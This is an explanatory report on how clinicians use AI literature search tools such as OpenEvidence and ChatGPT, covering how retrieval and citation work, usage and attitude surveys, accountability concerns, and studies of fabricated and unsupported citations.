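# Clinicians and AI medical literature search: accuracy, sources and responsibility for errors

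## How do clinicians use generative AI to search the medical literature?

In a generative AI literature search, a clinician asks a medical question in ordinary language and gets a written answer with citations instead of a list of papers to read. The systems use large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge amounts of text and write answers by predicting likely next words. Doctors, nurses and pharmacists use them to choose treatments, check drug information and look up guidelines. Some use general-purpose models such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Others use clinical search tools, which are made for clinicians and answer medical questions from the literature. The best known is OpenEvidence, an American service that launched in 2023.

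Physicians' use of AI to search and summarize medical literature has grown quickly. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), conducted among 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026, found that nearly 40% used AI to summarize research and standards of care, up 26 percentage points from 2024. In a survey by Doximity, which runs an online network for physicians, literature search was the most common use of AI, at 35% of physicians in January 2026, up from 22% in April 2025.

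### Finding evidence before generative AI

A clinician with a question about treatment used to have a few places to look. PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's free index of biomedical papers, returns a list of records that the searcher then has to read. Professional societies publish guidelines, in which a committee weighs the studies and recommends a course of action. Edited references such as UpToDate, a subscription product, provide expert-written summaries of clinical topics. Librarians run searches for clinicians who lack the time or training, and can report which databases and search terms they used.

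Physicians left many of their questions unanswered. *How are clinicians utilizing AI to answer medical questions?* (2026), a post on the family medicine blog Common Sense Family Doctor, describes a study from the turn of the century in which John Ely and colleagues watched 103 family physicians at work and recorded 1,101 questions. The physicians sought answers to 399 of them, spent under two minutes on average, and nearly always asked a colleague or used a print source. They consulted a computer ten times. By 2022 the material had moved online, but time was still short. In a study of 31 generalist physicians, online resources could answer 93% of questions, but finding the answer took more than five minutes for 32% of questions.

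*Clinician Attitudes and Perceptions of Point-of-Care Information Resources* (Marceau, 2025) reports interviews with ten clinicians at a Boston hospital in the winter of 2021–22, shortly before generative AI search tools arrived. Nine used UpToDate for questions about diseases, and four used PubMed, Google Scholar or similar databases. For questions about drugs, a few phoned a pharmacy or asked a colleague. They wanted sources that were fast and familiar, but they also cared about credibility and counted a lack of citations against a product. One neurologist liked having links to the references so they could read the primary research. Ten people at one hospital, nine of them under 40, cannot represent the profession, though their preference for a quick, edited source is unsurprising.

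With each of these older sources, a reader could find out who had vouched for the content. Journal editors and peer reviewers had approved the paper, a committee had signed the guideline, and UpToDate's authors put their names and financial disclosures on the topic page. No one has vouched for an LLM's written answer in this way. *Searching* (Schenkel, 2025), a short note for emergency physicians, draws on work by the information researcher Sundin to describe how people used to search for documents but now search for the information inside them and expect an answer. Readers can judge a document by its authors and publisher, but an answer may give them little to evaluate, which is why Schenkel thinks it matters so much whether a tool shows its sources.

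### From a question to a cited answer

Suppose a family physician has a 79-year-old patient with badly failing kidneys and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can cause strokes. The physician wants to know whether apixaban, a newer blood thinner, would suit the patient better than warfarin, an older one.

An LLM can answer from memory alone, without opening any papers. The software splits the question into word fragments, calculates a probability for every fragment that might come next given the question and the answer so far, picks one, and repeats until the answer is complete. Isaac Kohane, a Harvard physician and informatics researcher who tested GPT-4 before its release, said in The Harvard Gazette's *Machine healing* that "it's just trained to predict the next word." The model learns a great deal of medicine in training, so its answer about apixaban may well be right.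 But if the physician asks for references, the model produces them by the same process, and a plausible combination of authors, journal and year can be a fabricated reference, a citation to a paper that does not exist. The answer will also miss any guideline published after training.

In retrieval-augmented generation, the system first fetches documents and then writes its answer from them. OpenEvidence works this way, as do general-purpose models when they search the web before answering. Products differ, but typically the system takes a query, fetches and ranks documents, drafts an answer and cites its sources, and errors can enter at any step.

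The physician starts by typing a question. Martyniuk and McNeil (2026), two University of Toronto library staff, note in their review *OpenEvidence* that the product accepts long questions with several conditions and treatments in them, while most databases are searched with keywords. This is convenient, but the answer depends on what the physician thinks to mention. If a patient is on dialysis and the question mentions only "kidney disease", the search will look for evidence on a different group of patients. Martyniuk and McNeil also found that OpenEvidence often assumes the user practices in the United States, so Canadian physicians have to say where they work to get Canadian results.

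Next the system looks for passages that match the question. Typically its builders have cut the documents into short passages and converted each into an *embedding*, a list of several hundred numbers or more, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The software converts the question in the same way and compares the two lists, usually by the cosine of the angle between them, q·d / (|q||d|), where q is the question's list and d is the passage's. A score near 1 means a close match. Many systems combine this with ordinary keyword matching. But similarity of topic is a poor guide to whether a passage is relevant to a particular patient. A passage about apixaban in people with healthy kidneys, for example, scores well on this question. The search can also return only what is in the collection. If the collection has only a trial's abstract, the search may miss the sentence in the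 methods that excludes patients with severe kidney disease.

The search may find hundreds of passages, but only a limited number go to the model, so a ranking step scores them again, perhaps giving weight to the date, the journal or the type of study. An old guideline can outrank its replacement, or a small study with a striking result can displace a large trial. The physician sees the selected passages but not those that narrowly missed selection. Martyniuk and McNeil asked OpenEvidence's in-depth report feature the same question about cervical screening in April and May 2026. The April report had 13 references and the May report had 23, while UpToDate's article on the topic had 74. A single question proves little, and a longer list isn't necessarily better, but the selection changed considerably within a month.

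The model then drafts the answer, predicting each word from the question, the fetched passages and what it has written so far. Retrieval helps only by making some words much more likely, so the model can still fall back on what it picked up in training. It can also drop a qualifier or merge the findings of two trials. "No significant difference in bleeding" in a small study can become "equally safe" in the summary, which is a much stronger claim. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of 11 early evaluations, lists among the product's limitations its dependence on what the retrieval step supplies and errors of interpretation even when citations are accurate.

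Finally, the system attaches citations. Some systems have the model insert reference markers as it writes; others match finished sentences to passages afterwards. Because the references come from records the system has fetched, fabricated references are much less likely. This design does less to prevent unsupported citations, in which a real paper does not back the statement it is attached to. The paper may concern a different dose, or support only half of the sentence. Evaluations have to test for fabricated and unsupported citations separately. For example, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, examined whether references existed and what kind of papers they were, but did not establish whether those papers supported the clinical claims. To find that out, someone has to open the cited source and check that it says what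 the summary says and applies to the patient, which the rest of this report calls verification.

### The products and what they draw on

OpenEvidence began with material that its founder and chief executive, Daniel Nadler, says it could use freely, such as documents from the Food and Drug Administration and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It then bought access to journals. Its agreement with the publisher of the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) covers everything the publisher has released since 1990, according to an OpenEvidence announcement (2025). The JAMA Network's deal covers the full text of 13 journals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *JAMA signs multi-year deal with OpenEvidence to inform AI-powered medical search engine*. Knowledgespeak reports that Wiley has also licensed more than 400 journals and the Cochrane reviews, which pool the trials on a question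 under strict rules. UBC Wiki's *Open Evidence* reports that the tool also covers over 35 million publications in PubMed. PubMed mostly holds abstracts, so how much of the text OpenEvidence has probably varies a lot between journals.

The company trains its models on peer-reviewed literature and avoids the open internet, an approach it sums up as "gold in, gold out". This conflates training a model on papers with retrieving and citing them. Training on good papers may improve a model's guesses, but only retrieval and citation let a reader trace a sentence to a paper. Nadler has confirmed that the model trained on NEJM's full text, but Martyniuk and McNeil could not tell from the press releases whether it also trained on the full text of other licensed content. A library guide from Quinnipiac University notes that the answers draw on peer-reviewed literature but have not themselves had peer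 or expert review.

UpToDate Expert AI, which the publisher Wolters Kluwer announced in September 2025, draws only from UpToDate's own content, according to the company's *UpToDate Expert AI*. That content has 7,600 contributors (Southwick, 2025). Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer jumps into the AI market* describes the product as closed off from the wider web. Each answer shows the assumptions behind it and links to the supporting UpToDate text, which opens in the same window, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Fast, trusted clinical AI answers*. An advantage of this approach is that named people wrote and edited the source material. However, the tool cannot draw on a study that UpToDate's editors have not yet included, and it can still misstate a well-edited page when it drafts an answer.

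UpToDate and OpenEvidence also differ in price. UpToDate costs $579 a year, according to Martyniuk and McNeil, while OpenEvidence is free to verified health professionals in the United States and Canada. OpenEvidence is funded by advertising and venture capital, according to Open Pharma's *OpenEvidence at ISMPP Annual*. In its advertising policy, the company promises to keep advertisements clearly separate from the generated answers.

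*Public Interest in an AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support Tool* names DynaMed AI and ClinicalKey AI as leading products of the same type as OpenEvidence, but found that OpenEvidence accounted for 98.7% of internet searches for the three products up to mid-2025. Other kinds of clinical software are also starting to include literature search. Abridge (2026), whose main product writes up notes from conversations with patients, has licensed NEJM and JAMA content so that clinicians can look up evidence in the same place. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that clinicians are taking up both general-purpose models and specialized medical tools, often for different tasks.

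### What clinicians ask: the JAMA study

The fullest account of actual use is *Clinician Use of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Clinical Information Platform*, which Patel, Finlayson and colleagues published in JAMA on 15 October 2026. They used OpenEvidence's own records, which is much better than asking doctors to recall what they did. The records covered 952,008 verified US clinicians, including 556,200 physicians, and about 271 million questions between January 2024 and June 2026. Over that period, the number of clinicians active in a given month rose from 355 to 703,265, according to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026).

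They also returned and asked more questions. The Austrian medical site Gesund.at's *KI im Praxisalltag* (2026) reports that the average active user's monthly questions rose from 18 to just under 40. Over the whole period, nurse practitioners and physician assistants averaged 44.5 questions per active month, and physicians averaged 37.1. Multiplying active users by questions per user gives roughly 28 million questions for June 2026, the final month. Nadler later told Fierce Healthcare that August was on track for more than 40 million (*OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI*). That would be remarkable growth for two months, unless the company counts questions differently from the researchers.

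Younger doctors use it most. The study compared each group's share of use with its share of the physician workforce, so a ratio of 1 would mean use in proportion to the group's size. The ratio was 2.54 for physicians within ten years of graduation and 1.84 for residents and fellows, who are still in training. Cancer and blood specialists, internists and family physicians asked more questions than their share of the workforce would predict. Ophthalmologists, orthopedic surgeons and radiologists, whose work centers more on procedures or images, asked fewer.

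The researchers had an LLM sort 38.8 million of the questions by purpose and topic, and 51.9% concerned a clinical decision. Treatment and management made up 33.1% of physicians' questions, drug information 14.1% and diagnosis 13.9%. The rest included general medical knowledge, requests for particular studies or guidelines, teaching materials and paperwork such as appeals to insurers. So the typical user already has a diagnosis in mind and wants to know what to do about it. But Jeannot (2026), in *OpenEvidence*, a commentary for Swiss doctors, points out that most published evaluations deal with diagnosis or with questions in the style of the US licensing exam, and that reliability on choosing a treatment or a dose remains largely unknown.

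Depending on the specialty, between 35% and 88% of questions fell outside the asker's own field. For surgeons, 70% of questions were on nonsurgical topics. Anupam Jena, the study's corresponding author, treats this as one of its two main findings in Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. The 88% figure is for emergency medicine, where doctors see every kind of illness and questions about other fields are routine. Still, a surgeon asking about diabetes is using the tool where it helps most and where a wrong answer is hardest to spot. Jeannot connects this with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other information shows it is wrong, though the study did not test for it.

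The study also did not test whether the answers were correct. Its records show what people asked, but not how clinicians judged the replies or what happened to patients. They also don't distinguish questions asked during an appointment from those asked the evening before or while studying. *Engaging With Medical Evidence in the Age of AI*, an accompanying editorial by Khera, Bibbins-Domingo and Ross, describes these gaps. In the passage reproduced by Common Sense Family Doctor, the editorial acknowledges that returning users suggest perceived value, but adds that "engagement is not evidence of patient benefit." The study also covers only one product in one country. It leaves out clinicians in the UK and the EU, who could use OpenEvidence until the company withdrew it there in April 2026, according to Telecare Aware's *OpenEvidence app access terminated in the UK and EU*.

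Three of the paper's authors work for OpenEvidence, and the JAMA Network, which published the study, licenses its content to the company. Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital led the work with federal funding. These ties give little reason to doubt a count of logged questions, but they would matter much more if the paper had claimed that the answers were good.

According to Jeannot, the editorialists also warn that a reference under a sentence does not guarantee that the tool has interpreted the paper correctly or that the paper applies to the patient. They raise the open question of whether ready-made summaries help trainees learn or let them skip the effort that builds clinical reasoning. Trainees are among the heaviest users of these tools.

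Question counts also don't measure changes in how a person uses the tool. The New York Times spoke to Ben Long, a doctor in Corinth, Mississippi, and a self-described AI skeptic, who was reassured that OpenEvidence relies on peer-reviewed information. Long first used the app to look up facts, but he now treats it as "a consultant, a thought partner" and argues through cases with it. A doctor can open a source to confirm that a dose is right, but it is less clear what they would open to check a line of argument.

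### Accuracy, provenance and accountability

Clinicians who worry about these tools and researchers who study them often use "trust" to cover three separate concerns.

An answer is accurate if it is right for the patient. For the woman with failing kidneys, that means apixaban is the better choice, at the dose in the summary. Provenance is the traceable path from a statement to its source, including how that source was chosen. An accurate answer can have poor provenance, as when a model gives sound advice from memory and cites an irrelevant paper. Even if every link works and every sentence matches its source, the advice may still be wrong for her because the trials enrolled people with healthy kidneys.

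Vendors have started to build features that describe the sources behind an answer. In July 2026, OpenEvidence (2026) introduced EvidenceGrade, which rates the strength of the evidence for each answer from A (strong) to D (minimal). A physician can see from the grade when a recommendation rests on weak evidence. But the grade covers only the evidence the system selected, so it doesn't show whether the search missed a better trial.

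Accountability means being answerable for an error, whether to a patient, an employer, a licensing body or a court. Better accuracy makes errors rarer, and good provenance makes it easier to reconstruct what went wrong, but neither determines who has to answer for an error. In a 2025 notice on its website, OpenEvidence called its product "an experimental technology demonstrator" and said that it gave no medical advice, diagnosis or treatment. In a later blog post quoted by TechTarget, the company describes such tools as "an aid to clinical judgment rather than a substitute for it." According to Martyniuk and McNeil, users must attest that they are licensed health professionals, who already answer to a licensing body for what they prescribe, before they can use the full version.

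## What worries do clinicians report?

Clinicians worry most that an AI answer will look right but be wrong, and many expect to be blamed if they act on it. Many use the tools despite these worries. *Survey* (2026), published in April by epocrates, which makes a drug and clinical reference app, polled 519 clinicians, about seven in ten of whom used AI at work. Lack of trust was a problem cited by 82% of all respondents and 89% of AI users.

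These figures cover AI of every kind, including software that writes up patient notes. A doctor who distrusts the note-taking software but is happy with the search tool could count as distrustful. Interviews show more clearly what worries clinicians about search in particular, but they involve too few people to show how common each worry is.

### Early fears among systematic reviewers

Specialists in systematic reviews, which gather and assess all the studies on a question by a set method, described many of these worries soon after ChatGPT appeared. For *Appraising the Potential Uses and Harms of Large Language Models*, Yun, Marshall and colleagues (2023) interviewed 16 of these specialists from five countries in March and April 2023, including clinicians, methodologists and journal editors. The US National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health funded the work. The researchers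 gave three LLMs the titles of recent Cochrane reviews and had them write evidence summaries without searching the literature. Each specialist then read two of these summaries, plus one on a topic they had recently reviewed.

All 16 participants found at least some of the summaries almost indistinguishable from real reviews at first glance, which made the errors more worrying. Ten feared that readers would draw misleading conclusions. One professor read a summary on their own topic and found conclusions that their review had not supported with any evidence. A guideline developer wanted to trace every figure to its original trial but couldn't. Many of the references were impossible to find, often because the model had made them up.

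The experts also worried about accountability. A journal editor explained that when a published review contains an error, the journal asks the authors to correct it. The editor could not see how that would work with a text that no person had written.

Clinical search tools now fetch documents before they answer, so the complaint about missing and invented references is partly out of date. One epidemiologist in the study asked for something close to today's products, an LLM joined to a PubMed search, with highlighting to show where each piece of information came from. The professor who had found the unsupported conclusions also pointed out that verifying every number may take more time than drafting with an LLM saves. Retrieval makes this verification easier but doesn't remove the need for it.

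### Physicians as filters

Kerman, Siden and colleagues (2026), in *I Double Checked It with My Own Knowledge*, asked 22 US generalist physicians to work through three mock cases with ChatGPT-4 and then interviewed them by video. Half had three years of experience or less, and the most experienced had 32. The physicians treated the chatbot as one more source of information, checked its output against what they already knew, and kept what seemed relevant to the patient. The researchers called this "physician as filter". The physicians trusted the chatbot less when it gave no references.

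The study tested ChatGPT-4, which is now several generations old, and used mock cases, where no patient could be harmed. It is therefore better evidence of how physicians judge an answer than of how often they would find a current tool inadequate.

Physicians who rely on their own knowledge to check AI output catch only the errors they know enough to notice. For *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 trainee general practitioners in south-west Germany between March and June 2026. Nine relied on their own knowledge to judge the output, and one said that to notice a wrong answer, "I have to have a certain amount of knowledge." Twelve had come across hallucinations, which are false or invented content that an LLM presents as fact. Invented references were a typical form. Nine described a false sense of security, in which the AI agrees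 with the doctor and the doctor feels surer than the evidence warrants. Three admitted that an answer had strongly influenced them.

All these trainees used AI, mostly ChatGPT or the AI features in Amboss, a medical reference popular in Germany. They mentioned OpenEvidence only occasionally. The researchers had contacted 48 trainees, and those who agreed to talk were probably more interested in AI than the rest.

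The trainees also explained why they ask AI. General practitioners often work alone, and one trainee said that in a hospital you call the senior physician, but in a practice you are more inclined to ask the AI. Another thought the temptation to accept an answer was much stronger when you don't know it yourself and have no colleague to argue with. Doctors may therefore want the tool most when they are least able to judge its answers.

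In the Stanford-led study *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (January 2026) observed 12 US clinicians, half of them trainees, instead of relying on their recollections. Each received $100 to think aloud while working through two difficult cases drawn from real patient records. In one, a woman with a double lung transplant, pneumonia, poor kidney function and a severe penicillin allergy needed an antibiotic. One participant talked through a complete antibiotic plan before asking the LLM about the dose of vancomycin for a patient with damaged kidneys. The reply ran to several paragraphs and included alternative treatments, but the participant scanned down to the dose and ignored the rest.

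Clinicians used the LLM to look up facts in 86% of encounters, and in 70% they skimmed the reply for a number, a drug name or a sign that their plan was acceptable. A hospitalist, a doctor who treats hospital inpatients, called it "basically like UpToDate but faster". A radiation oncology resident compared it to a smart medical student who finds facts quickly but whose clinical judgment you wouldn't trust. Several participants thought the model could do more but deliberately limited how they used it. The resident said, "I don't want it driving the reasoning unless I ask for it."

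With 12 people and two cases each, these percentages cover at most 24 encounters. Still, they show a kind of caution that probably wouldn't show up in a questionnaire. The clinicians limited their exposure to bad reasoning by asking narrow questions. But someone who stops reading after finding the expected dose may also miss a warning further down.

### What the surveys cover

Most surveys don't separate worries about AI search from worries about other AI tools. Among the AI users epocrates polled, 57% used AI for documentation and 54% for research or literature review, and they complained of both documentation errors and hallucinations. In its article, epocrates singles out one problem with search. A clinician can check an answer about a particular guideline fairly easily, but a summary of a large body of evidence from unspecified sources is much harder to check, especially on an unfamiliar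 subject. The point is sound, but it also suits a company that sells edited reference content. The company published neither the wording of its questions nor a response rate.

Sermo, an online network for physicians, polled its members about OpenEvidence. *How OpenEvidence AI is transforming clinical decision-making*, published by Sermo, reports that 60% of the doctors had only vaguely heard of the product and 37% had not heard of it at all, so nearly all of them were judging a tool they barely knew. A 2025 survey of 1,000 physicians by the career service Offcall found that 45% used OpenEvidence, according to an article on the Miami Herald's website. Sermo must have reached a very different group, perhaps with many members outside the United States, but it gives no date or sample size. Its poll is most useful for showing what doctors want before they try such a tool. Peer-reviewed validation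 was what 37% said would encourage them most, and only 16% chose time-saving features.

The AMA survey of early 2026 also covered AI in general, and 40% of physicians were equally excited and concerned about it. Patient privacy was the only area in which more of them expected AI to do harm than good. Seventy-one percent were concerned about privacy with tools their institution had not provided, compared with 42% for tools it had provided. This concern also applies to search tools, because clinicians often sign up for them on their own. Seventy percent of physicians were very or somewhat concerned about medical students and residents losing skills, and 28% about losing their own.

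Two small hospital studies are more relevant to AI literature search. *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists* (Bagla, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) surveyed everyone who provided direct patient care in the hospital medicine group of a large academic hospital in August and September 2025, and 54 of the 70 replied. Thirty-six used AI in their clinical work, although the hospital had not endorsed any tool. OpenEvidence was the main tool for 28 of them and ChatGPT for four. The AI users mostly asked miscellaneous clinical questions, such as what can cause a false positive on a urine drug screen. Only the 18 who did not use AI were asked about their concerns, so there is no data on what worried the OpenEvidence users, the group of most interest here. Of the 18, 14 preferred other resources such as PubMed, and seven doubted the accuracy of AI.

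The other study, *Clinician Use of a General-Purpose Large Language Model in Hospital Medicine* (Souaid, Ryu and colleagues, 2026), covers users of ChatGPT Enterprise in a two-month trial at the Mayo Clinic in January and February 2026. Twenty clinicians answered a survey near the start and 17 answered one at the end, and about nine in ten used the tool at both points. Half of the first group raised hallucinations, inaccuracies or unclear sources as a concern, as did 41% of the second. One respondent wrote of having to "double and triple check" the work. Several preferred tools that link to evidence, such as OpenEvidence, for higher-stakes questions.

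Both studies suggest that clinicians place more confidence in products built for medicine. Bagla and colleagues warn that this confidence may be unwarranted, because clinicians adopted OpenEvidence widely when there was little published research on how well it worked. Clinicians had judged older sources in much the same way. *Assessing How Healthcare Providers Find Information*, a survey of 124 providers at an academic center, found that only a third carried out traditional critical appraisal, which means examining a study's methods before relying on it. Physicians often judged UpToDate and similar references by reputation. Clinicians who trust OpenEvidence but distrust ChatGPT may therefore not have examined either tool.

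The largest survey specifically about search, *Current Landscape of Generative AI Use as a Search Engine* (Miwa, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026), questioned first- and second-year residents in Japan who sat a national training exam in January 2025. About a third of the examinees took part, and the researchers analyzed replies from the 2,850 who said whether they used generative AI as a search engine in clinical work, of whom 39.4% did. Overall, 64.6% knew that generative AI can confabulate, or make things up, and 58.4% knew that automation bias could affect their judgment. The survey measured only awareness of these risks, not worry about them. Only 12% had received any training in using AI for search.

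All this evidence comes mainly from doctors. Nine of the 54 hospitalists and seven or eight respondents in each Mayo survey were nurse practitioners or physician assistants, too few to compare with doctors. None of these surveys reports pharmacists' views separately, although drug questions are among the most common uses of the tools.

### Taking the blame

Practicing clinicians tend to fear that they alone will be held responsible for an error in a machine-written summary, whereas the 2023 reviewers feared that nobody would be. "Everything still falls on the clinician, but the AI has no accountability," one respondent told epocrates. An orthopedic surgeon on Sermo pointed out that the surgeon always signs the report, and a general practitioner there did not expect a court to sympathize with a doctor who blamed the AI. They may or may not be right about the law.

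The AMA asked physicians to rank seven regulatory actions by how much each would increase their trust in AI and willingness to adopt it. Clear liability frameworks ranked highest, with 31% of physicians putting them first. Physicians also wanted their ordinary malpractice insurance to cover AI tools. These findings weren't specific to search, but they are probably quite relevant to it, because physicians who use a search tool still make the decision and sign the prescription.

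Fourteen of the 17 German trainees told Dreher and colleagues that the decision remains the physician's, and they generally presented this as how medicine ought to work. A clinician can insist on making the decision and still object to carrying all the risk when a supplier's product gets the evidence wrong.

### Why do clinicians use tools they distrust?

The AMA has repeated its survey questions, and physicians' answers became more positive about AI as more of them used it. The share using AI for at least one task rose from 38% in 2023 to 72% in 2026. Over the same period, the share who thought that AI gave them an advantage in caring for patients rose from 65% to 76%, and the share more excited than concerned rose from 30% to 37%. Although epocrates writes that clinician trust "has eroded", it reports only one survey.

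Epocrates found that AI users report more distrust than non-users. Overall, 82% of respondents cited lack of trust, compared with 89% of those who used AI. If seven in ten respondents used AI, the figure for non-users must have been about 66%. Miwa and colleagues found a similar gap in knowledge among residents. Of those who searched with generative AI, 74.1% knew that it can confabulate, compared with 58.4% of the other residents.

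The simplest explanation is that people who use a tool see it fail. Most of the German trainees had seen this happen. Sam Ashoo, an emergency physician quoted by epocrates, says that colleagues who tried early chatbots found fake links and inaccurate summaries and have remained wary since. But a survey taken at one moment can't establish whether the use or the worry came first. Residents who are curious about AI may read about its faults before they start using it, and in Japan users were more than twice as likely as non-users to have had training.

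Clinicians who distrust a tool because they have seen it fail still use it, most obviously to save time. In the Mayo trial, 70% of the first group and 65% of the second named efficiency or time savings as a benefit, more than named any other. A doctor who doubts a summary can still use it to quickly find a useful paper or a forgotten side effect. But as the professor told Yun and colleagues in 2023, thorough checking uses up the time saved. The tool therefore saves time only when checking is quick or the clinician skips some of it. Finding out how often clinicians skip checks requires studies of their behavior.

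Many clinicians say they ask AI only about subjects they know well, but this doesn't explain well why clinicians in general use tools they distrust. The Stanford participants who made a plan before consulting the LLM did something similar. However, in the JAMA study of OpenEvidence's records, at least a third of questions in every specialty fell outside the asker's own field. The Japanese residents who used generative AI were slightly more likely to make it their main source for unfamiliar diseases (10.5%) than for familiar ones (8.7%). And 14 of the 17 German trainees used AI to suggest ideas, including diagnoses they had not thought of.

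There is better evidence that clinicians limit how much they depend on the tools. Among the Japanese users, textbooks remained the most common main source. Most of the hospitalists surveyed by Bagla and colleagues who used AI to choose tests or treatments did so "rarely", which the survey defined as up to a quarter of the time. It did not specify a quarter of what, so a doctor who consulted AI on every difficult case might have given the same answer. In the Mayo trial, the share of respondents who reported using ChatGPT for clinical reasoning fell from 55% to 29% between the two surveys, while documentation and research work became more prominent. The surveys were anonymous and the respondents partly different, so individuals may not have changed their habits. Every survey counts people who occasionally consult AI alongside other sources as users, and they can consistently use it this way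 and distrust it.

Some of the remaining variation in the results comes from the surveys' wording. Four of the surveys asked about concerns so differently that their percentages can't be compared directly.

| Survey | Who answered | Form of answer | Worried about accuracy | Worried about liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| epocrates | 519 clinicians, users and non-users | Wording unpublished | About 75% | 45%, together with regulation |
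| Sermo | Physicians, nearly all with little or no knowledge of OpenEvidence | Apparently one choice each | 44% | 16% |
| Bagla and colleagues | 18 hospitalists who did not use AI | Any number of reasons | 39% | Not among the reported reasons |
| Souaid and colleagues | 20, then 17 clinicians in a ChatGPT trial | Own words | 50%, then 41%, together with unclear sources | 15%, then 12%, together with patient harm, over-reliance and loss of skills |

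Sermo's percentages add up to 100, so each doctor could probably pick only one concern. A doctor worried about both accuracy and lawsuits would have had to leave one out, so the 16% for legal risk probably understates how many doctors worry about it. The epocrates phrase "lack of trust as a problem" is ambiguous. A clinician might agree with it because they distrust AI themselves, or because they think distrust among colleagues and patients is limiting its use.

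Clinicians can also trust an AI's answers while rating its sources poorly. In *Exploring the Role of AI in Managing Treatment Recommendations for Lymphedema* (Fabi, Egli and colleagues, 2026), 67 clinicians in 11 countries rated advice from GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, between January and March 2025. The advice was for six fictional patients with lymphedema, a chronic swelling caused by poor lymph drainage. The study tested treatment advice rather than literature search, and the clinicians knew that the advice came from ChatGPT. On a scale from 1 to 9, they gave it 3.2 for showing its sources and 2.7 for showing how current those sources were, yet their trust in its answers averaged 5.9. Residents trusted it more than board-certified doctors did (6.5 against 5.4), even though they rated its sources lower.

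## Do the cited papers exist, and do they support the summary?

Search tools now rarely cite nonexistent papers if they retrieve papers before answering. Much more often, they cite a real paper that supports only part of a sentence, or none of it. Clinicians complain most about invented references, but these are the easiest errors to notice.

### Five ways a citation can fail

The physician choosing between apixaban and warfarin for a 79-year-old with failing kidneys could encounter any of the failures below, which are listed roughly from easiest to hardest to spot.

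| Failure | In the apixaban case | How the physician could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Invented paper | The summary cites a trial that nobody ran | Search for the title |
| Wrong details | The trial is real, but the year or record number is wrong | Compare the reference with the PubMed record |
| Wrong subject | The link opens a real paper about knee surgery | Read the title of the linked paper |
| Unsupported statement | The summary reports less bleeding with apixaban, but the cited trial found no difference | Find and read the results |
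| Misapplied finding | The trial did find less bleeding, but in people with healthy kidneys | Read who took part and compare them with the patient |

Software can catch an invented paper by looking it up, so vendors can eliminate this failure more easily than the others. Wrong details do less harm if the reader can still find the paper, though finding it takes longer. It can be hard to tell wrong details from invention. If a reference has a real author and journal but its title matches no known paper, one reviewer may treat it as a garbled version of a real paper and another as a fabrication. Studies classify such references differently, which is one reason the fabrication rates they report vary.

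A chatbot can also name one source but link to a different page that does contain the information. *Prompt matters*, an evaluation of chatbot answers about Peyronie's disease (a condition that makes the penis curve), describes such links.

An unsupported statement takes longer to find than a nonexistent paper because the cited paper covers the same drug and disease, so the reader has to look for the passage that should support the claim. The paper may contradict the statement, not mention it, or support only part of it. A misapplied finding is even harder to spot because the statement matches its source.

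### Do the cited papers exist?

Two years ago, references that a model gave from memory were mostly unreliable. In *Evaluating a large language model's ability to answer clinicians' requests*, Blasingame, Koonce and colleagues (2025) report a test by librarians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. In March and April 2024, the librarians put 216 past questions from clinicians to the hospital's internal version of GPT-4. They didn't ask for references because they knew the model often made them up, but many answers included some anyway. For a random sample of 66 questions, pairs of librarians searched for all 162 references in PubMed, Google, Google Scholar and on journal websites. They could confirm 60 of them, or 37%.

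The answers were much better than the references. Of the 216 answers, 180 (83%) contained every key point of the librarians' own earlier answer, 35 contained some, and one contained none. The librarians did not check any facts that the model had added, so an answer counted in the 83% could still contain false statements. Still, the gap between 83% and 37% shows that a physician would have been wrong to judge the advice bad because a reference didn't exist, or to trust the references because the advice seemed good.

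This result is now out of date, as GPT-4 had no access to the literature in that test. Some of its references gave only partial details, such as an author and a year, so a few of the 102 missing papers may have been real ones that nobody could identify.

Retrieval has largely eliminated fabricated citations in OpenEvidence. Lotan and colleagues gave it 150 standardized prompts across five specialties and examined all 4,979 citations it returned, about 33 per answer. They confirmed none as fabricated and found three attribution errors. Most of the cited papers were recent and came from high-impact journals.

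Finding no fabrications in a sample limits how high the rate can plausibly be, though it doesn't prove that the rate is zero. If a fraction p of all citations were fabricated and each citation were an independent draw, the chance of seeing none in n citations would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit of p ≈ 3/n, which for 4,979 citations is 0.06%, or about one in 1,700. But citations within one answer are not independent, since the same search produced them. A more cautious calculation treats each of the 150 answers as a single draw, in which case up to 2% of answers could contain a fabricated reference.

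*Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*, a study by librarians, also found no invented papers among OpenEvidence's citations. The other five AI tools it tested all cited some, and 125 of ChatGPT's 177 citations were invented. General-purpose models sometimes do better. In a cardiology study, *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, no tool invented a reference in lists of up to ten, but 17% of ChatGPT-5's references were untraceable when the researchers requested longer lists.

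Turning on web search doesn't guarantee good references either. In March 2026, two orthopedic surgeons in Turkey asked ChatGPT-5.3, with web search enabled, how to manage open fractures, in which the broken bone is exposed through a wound. It answered under 15 headings, and they then asked for three PubMed references for each. *Accuracy, Relevance, and Redundancy of ChatGPT-5.3 References in Open Fracture Management* (Kutluay and Kondil, 2026) reports that only 11 of the 45 references were correct in every detail. Another 19 were real papers with a wrong year, title, journal or record number. The surgeons could not verify the other 15 as PubMed articles. These could include real textbooks and guidelines as well as invented references.

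The figure of 11 overstates ChatGPT's accuracy, because eight of those references were to the same review article, correctly cited under eight different headings. If the review counts once, only four of the 36 distinct sources had fully correct references. All 30 references that the surgeons could identify were relevant to their headings. ChatGPT seems to have been fairly good at picking relevant papers but poor at getting their details right.

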